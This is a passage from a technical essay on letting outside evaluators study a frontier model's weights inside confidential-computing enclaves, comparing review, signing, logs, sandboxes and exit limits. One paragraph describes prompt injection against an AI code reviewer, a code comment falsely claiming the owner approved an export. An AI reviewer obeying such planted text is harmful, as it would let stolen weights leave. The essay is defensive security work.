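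How much building new images slows the work also depends on the length of each run. If an experiment takes an hour, building a new image each time allows six runs a day, and keeping the model loaded allows eight. A team running long benchmarks may not mind the difference, but one that repeatedly moves a hook and checks a plot would get a tenth as many results if it built a new image for each change.

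### Waiting for review

The four-hour wait is a guess, and actual waits vary. At He and colleagues' company in 2026, the slowest tenth of pull requests with at least one human comment took about 73 hours or more from first commit to merge, which includes time the author spent writing and revising. A weight owner who assigns a reviewer to sit with the team could probably answer within minutes, at least during office hours.

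If the reviewer takes 10 minutes to read each change, one researcher's 24 changes a day take four hours, or half the reviewer's workday. An AI agent that edits and runs code without stopping could complete 72 of the 20-minute cycles in 24 hours, and reading those changes would take 12 hours. The owner would have to hire more reviewers, let changes queue or accept less careful reviews.

A team that knows its next steps in advance can reduce the number of reviews. To try eight layers, for example, researchers can write a loop over all eight and submit one image, which takes 240 minutes to review, 18 to build and start, and 16 to run. The total is 274 minutes, less than one day, whereas eight submissions made one after another would take eight days. Researchers can also submit independent experiments at the same time. Neither approach helps when they need the result from layer 14 to decide whether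 to look at layer 15 or write a different probe, as they do in much exploratory work.

### What a small diff shows

Reviewers normally read a diff, a list of the lines that changed since the previous version. This makes frequent review possible, because nobody has to reread the whole program to approve a new layer number. But a small diff can have large effects that a reviewer can't always see from the changed lines.

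| One-line edit | Effect | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hook layer 20 becomes 14 | Saves activations from a different layer | Only the diff |
| Hook saves `module` instead of `output` | Saves the layer's weights with its settings | The diff and knowledge of PyTorch |
| Hook saves every token instead of the last | Output grows with the length of the text | A limit on how much may leave |
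| New hash in the lock file | Replaces an entire package | The package's source and binary |
| New path to a saved probe | Loads a file that may run code | The file itself |

Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. On Monday, a researcher could add an unused function that saves debugging data, and on Thursday call it from a hook. A reviewer who saw only Thursday's diff would find a call to an already approved function. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to read code outside the diff and trace where the data goes.

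Even with the full program, it is hard to spot code that hides weights in results, because writing them into the last few decimal places can look like ordinary rounding or scaling. A reviewer can insist on fewer digits and smaller files, but this limits output and would protect the owner whether or not the reviewer understood the code.

### Automated review

An automated reviewer would remove most of the waiting. It could also run inside an enclave, so that the owner's staff need not read the researcher's test questions. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones stayed stable while automated review replaced much of the human review, which is somewhat encouraging. But reverts mostly reflect honest mistakes that someone noticed, so they are weak evidence of whether a reviewer would catch a person trying to steal something. He and colleagues also note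 that research on how well automated reviewers work is only beginning.

The error rate matters more when submissions are frequent. Suppose an automated reviewer misses a well-hidden leak 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. A dishonest researcher who submits 24 versions in a day has a 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%, chance of getting at least one through. The owner can reduce this chance to 5% by ending access at the first detected attempt.

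But the reviewer will sometimes flag honest code too. If it flags 5% of changes, an honest team making 24 a day will trigger about 1.2 false alarms a day. The owner can't end access each time, so a person has to investigate. At four hours per investigation, the team again loses more than half the day. The system therefore needs low rates of both false alarms and missed leaks, but making the reviewer stricter usually reduces missed leaks and increases false alarms.

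A language model that reviews code is also vulnerable to instructions hidden in the code. A researcher could, for example, write a comment telling the model that the owner has already approved an export. Bodea and colleagues list similar attacks, in which hidden instructions lead an AI agent to do something the user never asked for, such as emailing the contents of a private file. Their system limits such attacks by checking each action against fixed rules kept outside the agent, where it can't alter them.

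The owner could treat simple edits the same way. A short program could confirm that the only change to probe.py is the layer number and that the new number is within the model's range. It would give the same result every time, and comments in the code could not affect that result. It would approve the change from layer 20 to 14 in well under a second. A new probe or a rewritten scorer would still need a reviewer, and the owner would have to approve the simple edits by rule instead of by hash.

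## Approving signers, policies and public logs instead of single images

If the owner wants a rule that accepts new layer numbers, the key service must check something other than a list of approved hashes. It can check who signed the image, what the machine's software allows to start, whether an agreed group has authorised the version, or whether the image appears in a public log. To compare these checks, suppose the researcher again changes one number in probe.py, moving the hook from layer 14 to layer 15.

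### Release conditions in Confidential Space

Google's Confidential Space runs a container in a confidential virtual machine and issues a token that lists facts about the container, the machine and the GPU. The owner writes a condition on those facts, and the container gets access to the owner's key only if the condition holds. With the terms in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, an owner who wants one exact image could write:

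```
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:<digest>"
&& size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0
&& size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0
&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
&& assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == "ON"
```

The first line requires a specific container image. The next two reject a container if the operator has replaced its start command or environment variables. Otherwise, an operator could make the approved image start Python with a different program while the digest stayed the same. The fourth line accepts only supported production releases of Google's system image, and the last requires the GPU's confidential mode to be fully on. The GPU also has a developer mode, which follows the same steps with the protections disabled.

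NCC Group (2025), a security company, warned that if an owner omits the line that checks for STABLE, a container running on the debug version of Google's image may reach the owner's resources on Amazon's cloud.

To approve a signer, the owner replaces the first line with a condition on signatures:

```
['ECDSA_P256_SHA256:<key fingerprint>'].exists(f,
  f in assertion.submods.container.image_signatures
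    .map(s, s.signature_algorithm + ':' + s.key_id))
```

Confidential Space looks for the image's signatures, and the condition holds if one comes from the approved key. In a Google tutorial, a fictional bank owns the data and audits the image, so the approved key is the bank's own. Confidential Space supports only one GPU per machine, so this set-up suits small models, but other key services could apply the same kind of condition.

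### What a signature vouches for

With the digest condition, changing layer 14 to layer 15 stops the work until the owner adds a new digest. With the signature condition, a build service builds and signs the new image, the machine boots, and the key service releases the key without any action from the owner. In the earlier example, the cycle takes about 20 minutes instead of 260 because it no longer includes the four-hour review. The token still lists the image's digest, so the owner has a record of every version used to request the key, though not of what each version does.

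How much assurance a signature gives the owner depends on who holds the signing key. If the research team holds it, the owner knows only that the code came from the team. Any team member, or anyone who steals the key, can run any program on the weights. If the owner runs the build service, the service can apply fixed checks before signing, such as confirming that only the layer number has changed. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, the documentation for a product that issues identities to software, gives an example of such a rule, which accepts only images that a company's own release workflow has signed. If an independent auditor signs after reading the code, the owner gets a real review, but the researcher has to wait again.

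A signing process can also produce a valid signature for malware while its key stays safe, as in the second LiteLLM attack. A key service that trusted LiteLLM's signature would have accepted the malware.

The condition above also accepts every image the key has ever signed, so an intruder could start an old image with a known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about this attack. The owner can switch to a new key from time to time, but then someone has to re-sign the older versions that researchers still want to rerun.

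### Execution policies

A signature controls which image starts, but a machine may start other containers later. Container platforms divide the work between a program on the host that gives orders and an agent inside the virtual machine that carries them out. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes how a malicious host could start exactly the container that the owner expects, wait until that container has the key, and then order the agent to start another one that lets attackers in. Attestation doesn't prevent this because the key service checked the report before the second container existed.

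Parma is the design behind Microsoft's confidential containers on Azure Container Instances. It adds an execution policy, a file that lists what the agent may do for as long as the machine runs. The policy governs 17 kinds of action, including mounting a disk, creating a container, running a command, writing logs and dumping a program's stack. The check works like this:

1. The owner writes a policy p and calculates its hash, H(p).
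2. At launch, the host gives H(p) to the processor, which puts it in a field of the attestation report called host data. Nobody can change this field afterwards.
3. The host passes p to the virtual machine. The agent hashes the file it received and compares the result with the host data.
4. The key service checks the launch measurement L, which covers the operating system and the agent, and checks that the host data equals H(p). If both match, it releases the key.
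5. When the host later asks the agent to mount a container layer, the agent looks for that layer's dm-verity root hash in p and refuses if the hash isn't there. Before creating the container, it also checks the order of the layers, the start command, the environment variables and the working directory.

The owner doesn't trust the host but can safely let it supply H(p), because a different hash would fail step 4, and the right hash with a different policy would fail step 3.

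Johnson and colleagues present the guarantee as a proof by induction. The machine starts in a measured state that the owner accepts. Each later action changes the state, and the agent allows only actions in p. If no permitted action can break the protections, no sequence of permitted actions can either. The attestation report therefore covers containers that don't exist yet. The proof depends on the policy, so users have to check that they accept it.

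The Kata container software, which NVIDIA uses in its design for confidential GPU containers, can also put a policy's hash in host data on AMD machines and in a similar field on Intel ones, according to slides from a FOSDEM talk. In NVIDIA's example, the policy blocks a host administrator from running a command inside a container. NVIDIA also provides a tool that generates policies automatically.

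A policy that lists exact container layers doesn't speed up the researcher's edit. Editing the model layer number in probe.py changes the container layer that holds the script, so the agent refuses to mount it and the team needs a new policy with a new hash. To avoid this, the team can rewrite the script to read the model layer from an environment variable, HOOK_LAYER, and the owner can approve a policy that accepts any whole number from 0 to 79 for that variable. The FOSDEM slides suggest a similar approach, with a fixed image digest and certain environment variables allowed to vary.

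The researcher then starts another container in the same machine with the value 15, without building an image or repeating attestation. With the earlier figures, the cycle falls from 20 minutes to 5, three to load the weights and two to run, so 96 fit in a day. The owner knows the exact program and the range of values it can receive. The researcher can choose only a number, so cheating would require a flaw in the approved software or hardware. But this works only for changes that someone thought of beforehand. If the researcher looks at layer 15 and decides to write a new kind of probe, the owner has to approve a new policy.

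An owner could instead write a loose policy that lets Python run any script on the writable disk. Every edit would then take effect immediately. The induction would still hold, but it would prove very little, because the agent doesn't check code before Python runs it.

On a standard processor benchmark, adding a policy slowed programs by less than 1% beyond the 13% average slowdown from running in the enclave.

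### A list of authorised versions that can change

The key service can follow a rule for changing the list of approved hashes. Zhou and colleagues built dstack partly to stop a developer from winning users' trust with a harmless program and then replacing it with a malicious one. Its key service checks smart contracts, programs on a blockchain whose records everyone can read and whose rules no single party can override. Each application has its own contract, which lists the permitted code hashes, the machines that may run them and the approvals that a change requires. Another contract controls the key service and keeps a register of applications.

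For the layer-15 edit, the team builds the image and submits its hash to the application's contract. The people named in the contract sign, and the blockchain records each signature. Once enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list, the central contract updates its record, and the key service starts giving the application's keys to machines that run the new image.

Zhou and colleagues give no timings for an upgrade, but the wait depends mostly on how quickly the signers respond. Suppose the team, an auditor and the owner each have one vote and two votes are enough. The team can sign immediately, so the wait ends when either of the others approves. The team and the auditor can also approve code against the owner's wishes. If the owner insists on a veto, they must again review every edit. Letting the team approve changes alone is a version of signer approval with a public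 record.

Since the contract receives only a hash, it can't distinguish a new layer number from a rewritten program. To approve small edits faster, the parties would have to make an automatic checker one of the signers.

The contract solves the problem of old signed images, because an owner can require the team to remove a version from the list when it adds a fixed one. But removing a version has no effect on a machine that already holds the key.

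Dstack's key service, which generates the secrets that protect applications' data, is another target for attackers. In the simplest arrangement, each machine in the service holds the complete root key, so an attacker needs to break into only one. Zhou and colleagues offer an alternative that splits the key among the machines, so an attacker must break into a set number of them. A weight owner might prefer to run a separate key service that reads the same contract.

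### Requiring publication before an image runs

An owner can require every version to be recorded before it runs, instead of approving each one. Microsoft researchers developed this idea in a prototype called the Code Transparency Service. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues argue in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* that users can't review cloud software before it runs, because providers often update it weekly and sometimes have to fix a flaw urgently. They would let updates run before anyone reviews them, as long as each one leaves a permanent record.

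Whoever releases a version signs a statement, called a claim, that includes the version's hash. The service checks the claim against its rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. A user's software checks the attestation, the claim and the receipt before sending data to an enclave. The key service would make these checks for a weight owner.

The log is a hash tree like dm-verity's, except that it joins hashes in pairs and the service signs the root. Suppose it holds eight claims with hashes h₁ to h₈. A receipt for claim 3 contains the signed root and three hashes: h₄, H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and the combined hash of claims 5 to 8. Anyone with claim 3 can recalculate the root from these hashes. A log with a million claims needs only about 20 hashes per receipt. If the operator later removes or alters a claim, the log's root no longer matches the signed one.

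This adds almost no delay to the layer-15 edit, since the prototype can register 1,550 claims per second. The owner can also automate the checks. Someone signs a policy once, naming an enclave build they trust and the conditions it must meet. The enclave then builds and registers each new version, and the owner acts only when the policy changes.

The owner knows each version's hash, when it was registered and which person or build service vouched for it. Someone who controls a signing key can still run a malicious version, but must leave a signed record. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues write that later audits "detect and deter (but not prevent)" attacks that the automatic rules miss.

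A log can also limit the use of old versions. A receipt can show that a claim was still the latest for its program when the service issued the receipt. If the key service requires a receipt less than a day old, it rejects versions that the team replaced more than a day earlier. But this would also stop a researcher from rerunning Monday's probe on Thursday to check a result, unless the team registered it again.

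Apple and Google have built logs into services that let phone users send private data to large models in the cloud. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log. Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it, or when the related software updates become available, if that is sooner. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools Apple gives outsiders to inspect these releases and the rewards it offers for finding flaws.

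Apple would have to sign and log a release containing the new layer number, because its servers run only code that Apple has signed for them in advance. The servers have no remote shell or debugging tools and don't allow programs to generate new code while running, which would rule out notebooks and PyTorch's run-time compiler. Changes have to wait for a release, but in exchange users know that the software is public, or will be within 90 days, and that Apple can't secretly give one user different software.

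Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that the service would also run on Google's machines, with Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, the same sort of hardware an outside researcher would use. Apple added a public ledger of every machine in the fleet, which makes it harder to use a stolen signing key to pass off a machine as genuine. Apple still approves all the software, and it also checks the most sensitive components against evidence from at least two vendors.

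Google publishes hashes of the programs in its Private AI Compute service before those programs handle users' requests. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports on a 100-person-day review that Google commissioned from NCC Group. At the time, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could verify the service, although Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data.

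They also found gaps that would matter for research code. Google's example of the auditing procedure didn't enforce the check that each entry appears in the separate public log. The reviewers also couldn't immediately tell whether some programs read settings from configuration files that the log doesn't track. If the layer number were in such a file, the researcher could change it from 14 to 15 without creating an entry. An unlogged change would be harmless for a layer number, but not for a setting that chooses where the script sends its output.

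### When the weights have already left

With signatures and logs, the owner knows who is responsible for the code instead of knowing the code itself. This has worked for website certificates, the files browsers use to confirm a site's identity. Public logs now hold more than ten billion of them, and browser makers have stopped trusting some issuers that broke the rules. Someone who finds a bad certificate can cancel it, and the issuer's business suffers.

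Nobody can revoke a stolen copy of the weights. If an evaluator's code sends them to an outside server, the owner could learn from a perfect log which version did it and who signed it, but the thief would still have the model. The evaluator may be a small organisation that couldn't pay for the loss even if a court ordered it to. Accountability also does little against an intruder who uses a stolen key, since the log would list the victim as the signer.

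It does give honest organisations a reason to be careful, and a dishonest employee risks prosecution. This may be enough for a model that is worth little more than its rivals, but I don't expect an owner to rely on it for a model that could help someone build weapons.

Whether detection is useful also depends on how much can leave before someone notices. For a terabyte of weights:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy everything | Share copied in 1 day | Share copied in 90 days |
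|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | All | All |
| 1 gigabyte per day | 2.7 years | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10 megabytes per day | 274 years | 0.001% | 0.09% |

Over an ordinary network connection, a thief could copy all the weights before anyone reads the log. If outgoing traffic is limited to 10 megabytes a day, an auditor who reads the code three months late still finds the leak before much has been taken. The table is somewhat optimistic, because a thief could compress the weights first or take only the most valuable layers. The limit also has to be enforced outside the code it restricts. Google's service has lists of permitted outgoing connections, but Anderson and colleagues note that a malicious program could ignore them.

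Publishing code doesn't make it secure, but public scrutiny can lead people to find and fix flaws sooner, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues. Apple can expect this scrutiny because many people use its service and it pays for reports of flaws. Nobody will read the code of a probe that one team runs for two minutes and then replaces, unless somebody pays an auditor to do it.

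Spot checks don't fill the gap either. If a team runs 24 versions a day for five days, an auditor who reads 12 of the 120 at random has a 90% chance of missing a single malicious version. To catch it 95% of the time, the auditor would have to read 114. Automatic checks before registration cover every version, so they are more useful against a deliberate thief, though they catch only what their authors anticipated.

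### Logging code that has to stay secret

A log that contains only hashes can still reveal an evaluator's test code, because someone can guess the file and check the guess against the log. The weight owner has approved the rest of the image and may know an earlier version of probe.py. The owner could build 80 images, one for each possible layer number, and compare their hashes with the log to learn which layer the team is studying. The team can prevent this by adding a file of 32 random bytes to each image, which makes guessing infeasible. Anyone who later receives the code and the random file can still confirm that they match the log entry.

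Hashes also don't hide how often the team changes its code or when. A burst of new versions on the last evening might suggest to the owner that the team has found something. If the log is public, competitors could learn that someone is testing an unreleased model. The parties could keep the log between themselves, since each would have signed receipts as evidence if the other altered it.

The owner can't learn what went wrong from a log of hashes, however. If the outgoing data look suspicious, someone has to read the code, and the team might claim to have lost it. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest a registration rule for code that isn't public. The service would issue a receipt only after checking that a copy is in storage that auditors can read, and a policy can require that the software provider doesn't control that storage. In an evaluation, the key service would release the weights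 only after the team had deposited the exact code with an auditor whom both sides accept. The owner has the strongest reason to read the code but is the party the team least wants to show it to, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on when the auditor may open the deposit.

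## Running changing code inside a fixed, measured sandbox

A measured sandbox treats the researcher's script as data, whereas the methods described so far treat it as software that somebody has to identify or vouch for before it runs. The owner approves one image containing a program that runs unapproved scripts and limits what they can access. The researcher can then change probe.py as often as they like.

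The image holds a model server, a sandbox and an exit gate. The model server decrypts and loads the weights, then runs the model. The sandbox runs the script with no access to the network, the weight key or the server's memory. Data can leave the machine only through the exit gate, which applies the egress rules, such as limits on file size and on total output for the whole project.

### One script from upload to result

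Suppose probe.py looks for signs that the model has noticed a test, using the activations at layer 14.

1. The machine boots, passes attestation and receives the weight key. The server loads the weights once and keeps them loaded.
2. The researcher checks the attestation evidence too, then uploads probe.py and the test questions over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. A measured program, the launcher, hashes the script and adds the hash to a log.
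3. The launcher starts a fresh sandbox containing the script, Python and some temporary memory.
4. The script sends the questions to the model server and requests the activations at layer 14. The server checks that its rules allow the request, runs the model and copies the values into the sandbox.
5. The script trains a probe on the activations and writes the probe and its accuracy to a file.
6. The exit gate checks the file's format and size, deducts the size from the remaining allowance and sends the file to the researcher. If the file breaks a rule, it stays inside.
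7. The launcher deletes the sandbox and everything in it, while the model stays in memory.

To try layer 15, the researcher uploads the edited script and repeats the process from step 2. The measurement stays the same, nobody reviews the edit, and the model doesn't reload, which makes the two-minute cycles in the earlier example possible.

In this design, the script can't install an ordinary PyTorch hook, because a hook could read the weights. The server has to supply activations through its own interface, and the researcher can study only what that interface exposes. An owner could instead put the script and the model in one sandbox. Any hook would then work, including one that changes the computation in unplanned ways, but the script could read every weight, and only the exit gate would stop the weights from leaving.

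### What the evidence covers

Attestation still proves that genuine hardware started this server, sandbox and gate with these limits, but it proves nothing about the script, because the script isn't measured.

The owner therefore has to decide whether any script, even one written by an expert attacker, could get more data out of the sandbox than the rules allow. This is much harder than deciding whether one script is harmless, but the owner has to do it only once for each image and can spend weeks on it before the evaluation begins. However, a flaw found later casts doubt on every session that used the image.

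The log of script hashes restores a record of what ran. The launcher can chain the entries in the same way as a measurement register:

head_new = H(head_old ‖ H(f) ‖ H(o))

Here f is the script and o is the file that left through the gate. With SHA-384, the latest head is 48 bytes, so it fits in the report's 64-byte free data field and leaves 16 bytes for a verifier's random challenge. If someone later removes or reorders entries, the log no longer hashes to the signed head. This works because the launcher is measured and the script cannot write to the field.

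The research team can use the same record to show a regulator that a particular script and model produced a published result, provided the server also logs a hash of the weights. The launcher can hash notebook cells too, which the earlier arrangements missed. A cell may depend on variables that earlier cells created, so an auditor would need all the cells in order, and the chain preserves that order.

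The log doesn't show what a script did. To find out, an auditor has to get the script and read or rerun it, so the deposit arrangement from the previous section is still useful.

### Ryoan and the attested sandbox

Attesting a sandbox instead of the code inside it goes back at least to *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), which considered people who send tax documents or genetic data to an online service. They can't tell what the service's code does with their data, and the company doesn't want to publish the code. Ryoan runs the company's code, which it calls a module, in a sandbox inside an SGX enclave. The enclave protects the data from the machine's operator, and the sandbox stops the module from passing the data on.

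The processor attests the sandbox, which checks the module. Users need to audit only the sandbox. In the prototype, the sandbox identifies a module by the public key that signed it, so the company can release a new version of the module without changing the hardware measurement.

A module may read files and use the network while it is setting up. Once it receives a user's data, it loses access to the operating system and has to work with files in memory. The parties agree in advance on a formula for calculating the output's size from the input's size, and the sandbox pads or cuts each output to fit, so an operator watching the traffic learns nothing from the size. Running time is also visible from outside, so Hunt and colleagues suggest allowing only a few fixed durations. With eight allowed durations, a module can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits through its running time.

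Ryoan resets the module after each request so that it keeps nothing about the user. Restarting the module completely would be slow. In Ryoan's tests, a virus scanner took about 24 seconds to load and 0.124 seconds to check an email. Ryoan therefore saves the module's state once it has loaded and restores that state after each request. A research sandbox can save time in a similar way by resetting the script's environment and leaving the model loaded.

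Ryoan's guarantees don't fully carry over to model evaluation. Ryoan sends the result to the user who supplied the secret data, so it doesn't matter if the result reveals those data. In an evaluation, the secret is the model owner's weights, and the result goes to the person who wrote the untrusted script.

Hunt and colleagues do handle a similar case, in which a company has secrets of its own. Ryoan labels data with the parties whose secrets they may contain, and only a party's own module can remove its label. In one example, the genetics company 23andMe sends processed health data to Amazon's machine-learning service. When the prediction comes back, a second 23andMe module checks that it doesn't reveal the company's methods and then removes the company's label. The exit gate has to do the same for the weights, so their owner must write or approve the gate.

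Ryoan also lets a module process each input only once, which leaves little chance to collect a secret gradually. But a research team may run hundreds of scripts on the same weights, so the owner has to limit the total output over the project as well as the size of each result. The running total must persist across restarts.

Ryoan's protection slowed image recognition by 27%, email scanning by 48%, translation by 91% and a simple health classifier by 419%. The classifier did so little computing that most of its running time was fixed overhead. These figures combine measurements on a laptop with emulation of features that processors didn't yet have, so they are a poor guide to the slowdown in a confidential virtual machine today. A more lasting obstacle is that Ryoan forbids modules to generate code while running, which would rule out PyTorch's run-time compiler.

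*Chiron* (2018) adapted Ryoan to machine learning, so that a customer could train a model with a provider's secret code. The enclave attests the sandbox, and the sandbox attests the training software. Only the customer whose data trained the model can query it, so Chiron doesn't have to address what the model's answers reveal about the data. An outside evaluation does have to address what its results reveal about the model, because its purpose is to give information about the model to someone other than the owner.

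### Protecting the script from the owner

The researcher's test questions reach the model server unencrypted. The server may contain inference code that the owner won't show anyone, so the researcher can't check that the code doesn't save the questions. Bucknall and colleagues argue that without adequate privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust an evaluation's independence or results. The server therefore also needs a sandbox that prevents it from contacting the network or keeping any data after the session.

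2cVM, a design by Thijsman and colleagues, puts each participant's code in its own sandbox within one confidential virtual machine. The prototype uses WebAssembly, a portable format whose programs can use only their own memory and the functions the runtime grants them.

The parties agree on the manifest, and one of them sends it to the measured agent, which then rejects any replacement until someone resets the machine. Each party then checks the attestation and uploads its code or data. The agent quarantines new code and discards it if it fails the import check described earlier. When everything has arrived, the agent connects the components as the manifest prescribes and runs them. Each party can collect only the outputs that the manifest assigns to it. For an evaluation, the manifest could let the script call the model server and let only the exit gate write files for the researcher.

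The owner can't learn from the manifest what those files will contain. Thijsman and colleagues describe their guarantee as "one of access control, not information-flow control". A component with permission to write results could put secret information in them without breaking any rule. The most important part for a weight owner is a filter between the components and the outputs, which Thijsman and colleagues suggest but leave to future work.

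The prototype also needs more work before it could run an interpretability experiment. Thijsman and colleagues tested it on a processor without a GPU, and it doesn't verify who is submitting code. Only one component can hold a given system interface, such as file access. WebAssembly works best with languages such as Rust and C, while most research code is in Python. Thijsman and colleagues mention gVisor as a possible replacement for WebAssembly that would make existing software easier to adapt.

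Speed depends on how a program uses memory. Both layers of protection together added about 6% to the running time of a matrix multiplication and 14% to that of a small image classifier, but random lookups in a database ran at about half their normal speed. This slowdown would often be acceptable for an analysis script if the model ran on the GPU outside WebAssembly.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, restrict which functions hidden code can call. They reason that secret inference code consists of many small operations, such as adding two arrays, that nobody needs to hide. A party can black out parts of its code, and a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other party reads the rest. The code runs only after both parties approve it.

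This only partly worked in a trial on one of Google's models. Replacing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, so there was some code the evaluators could not inspect or restrict. AVERI, the evaluating institute, knew this and accepted it.

Trask and colleagues' method also requires approval for each version of the script. If the researcher changes layer 14 to layer 15, both parties have to approve it again. Trask and colleagues report that the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review rather than computing overhead. A sandbox could remove much of the review, though the parties would still have to negotiate what may leave it.

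### Separately attested workloads in one machine

The owner can also separate the script from the model by running them as different pods. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* describes dstack-capsule, a system that gives each pod in a shared confidential virtual machine its own attestation report. The model server, the script and the exit gate could each be a pod with its own hash.

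The machine starts in a privileged mode, in which administrators install storage, networking and other system components. A controller then triggers what the developers call a privilege fuse. From then on, RTMR3 accepts no further entries and the machine rejects any pod that requests special permissions. Restarting the machine doesn't undo this. The owner can keep one set of reference values for the platform while pods start and stop.

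Key release can follow the same division. Before the key service gives a pod its keys, it checks a signed statement containing the hash of that pod's specification. The owner could tie the weight key to the model server's hash, so the research pod would never qualify for it. The specification also lists the network destinations the pod may contact, so a verifier can use the hash to confirm that the research pod was allowed to reach only the model server and the exit gate.

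If the script is in the pod's image and the researcher changes layer 14 to layer 15, the pod gets a new hash, so the evidence identifies the exact version. The platform's measurement stays the same and the model stays loaded, so the new pod can start in seconds, but the owner has to decide whether the server should accept pods with unapproved hashes. If the pod instead receives the script as data after starting, its hash doesn't change and the owner needs the log again.

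The main weakness for this purpose is that the pods share one operating-system kernel. dstack-capsule encrypts each pod's storage separately and gives a container's administrator account no special rights outside the container, but a kernel flaw could still expose the model server's memory to the script. Confidential Containers avoids this by giving each pod its own virtual machine, which uses about 2 GB of memory per pod. That matters to a company running dozens of small services on one host, but it is very little next to the memory a large model uses, so a weight owner has good reason to choose the stronger separation.

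### A fixed menu of operations

An owner who doesn't want outside code near the model can offer a list of permitted operations instead. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued, like Charnock and colleagues, for access that goes beyond querying. Alejandro Tlaie, of the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, has since proposed a way to provide it in a paper for ICML, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*. His design combines confidential computing with an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which gives evaluators analytical signals but not the raw weights. A governed egress pipeline limits how much information about the model can leave the environment.

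McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four operations in Pour Demain's design:

| Operation | What it does | A possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Copies a layer's values while the model processes a text | Training a probe for test awareness |
| Representation steering | Adds a chosen vector to a layer's values, h′ = h + αv | Checking whether behaviour changes when the model's sense of being tested is weaker |
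| Expert-routing analysis | Records which sub-networks, or experts, handle each token, in models that use only a few of them at a time | Finding experts that respond mainly to dangerous topics |
| Input gradients | Calculates how much a small change in each part of the input would change a chosen output | Finding the words that caused a refusal |

The researcher sends a request such as "capture layer 15, last token only". Moving from layer 14 to layer 15 changes one value in the request, so nobody has to approve new code. The owner can study all the operations before the evaluation starts and set limits on their inputs.

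The researcher relies on the owner's interface to return accurate activations. A bug or deliberate tampering in the capture operation could alter them, and the results might not show it. Letting both parties inspect the interface's code can reduce this risk, even if the rest of the server stays secret.

Tlaie judges the underlying confidential-computing hardware and software to be "production-ready", but the interface is a concrete design that still has to be built and tested. He recommends a pilot facility with a limited scope. Pour Demain has tried part of this approach by running vllm-lens, an open-source interpretability library, in an enclave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

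A menu and a sandbox work well together. With a menu alone, the researcher has to take activations out of the machine to train a probe on them, whereas a sandboxed script can train the probe inside the machine and send out only the finished probe. The script still needs an interface to the model server, and the menu's four operations would be a reasonable start.

### What activations and gradients reveal about weights

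Whichever design the owner chooses, the rules for what may leave the sandbox matter more once nobody reads the script. These rules are not simple, because activations and gradients both depend on the weights.

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W:

y = Wx

The input x and the output y are activations. Each pair a researcher sees gives a set of equations in which the weights W are the unknowns. With enough different pairs at sufficient precision, the equations have only one solution. Real layers add other steps between these multiplications, and a researcher may see only some of the values. This makes the problem harder, but the activations still carry information about W.

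Gradients carry it more directly. If s is a score calculated from y, such as the probability of a refusal, the gradient with respect to the input is

∂s/∂x = Wᵀ (∂s/∂y)

This is a weighted sum of the rows of W, so every input gradient is a mixture of weights. In a full model, the gradient combines many such matrices, and separating them is much harder. Gradients with respect to the weights have as many numbers as the model has weights, and Tlaie's menu does not include them.

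A limit on bytes covers both cases without any analysis of the script, because a file of B bits can carry at most B bits of information about the weights, whatever program wrote it. The owner can compare the total allowance with the size of the model. In the earlier example, 10 megabytes a day amounted to 0.001% of a terabyte.

The byte limit doesn't protect small secrets. The number of values in a captured activation equals the layer's width, which is part of the architecture the owner wants to hide and fits in a few bytes. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the total size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. The server could hide the width by returning a fixed number of random mixtures of the values. Researchers could still train many kinds of probe on these mixtures, but they couldn't examine individual units, and the probes would probably lose some accuracy.

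### What an exit limit costs the research

Suppose a layer has 4,096 values, each stored in 16 bits, and the gate lets out 10 megabytes a day.

| Result | Size | Time to export at 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 test scores | 200 bytes | Under a minute's share |
| One linear probe | 8 KB | About a minute's share |
| Activations for 1,000 texts, one layer, last token | 8 MB | Most of a day |
| The same for every token, with 200 tokens per text | 1.6 GB | 164 days |
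| The same for all 80 layers | 131 GB | 36 years |

The limit hardly affects a team that knows what it wants to measure, because the team can keep sending out scores and probes. Steering experiments also use little of the limit, since the result is usually the model's text output. Apollo Research gives steering as one reason outside evaluators need white-box access, since Anthropic used it in its alignment evaluation of Mythos Preview.

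This limit mainly hinders exploration. Researchers often don't know which pattern they are looking for until they have seen the data, so they save activations from many layers and go through them over several weeks. Under the limit, they would have to choose a summary first, look at it, and write another script if it wasn't the right one. A sandbox makes that bearable because each new script is quick to run. With only a menu, the team couldn't calculate its own summaries inside and would have to use the allowance on raw activations.

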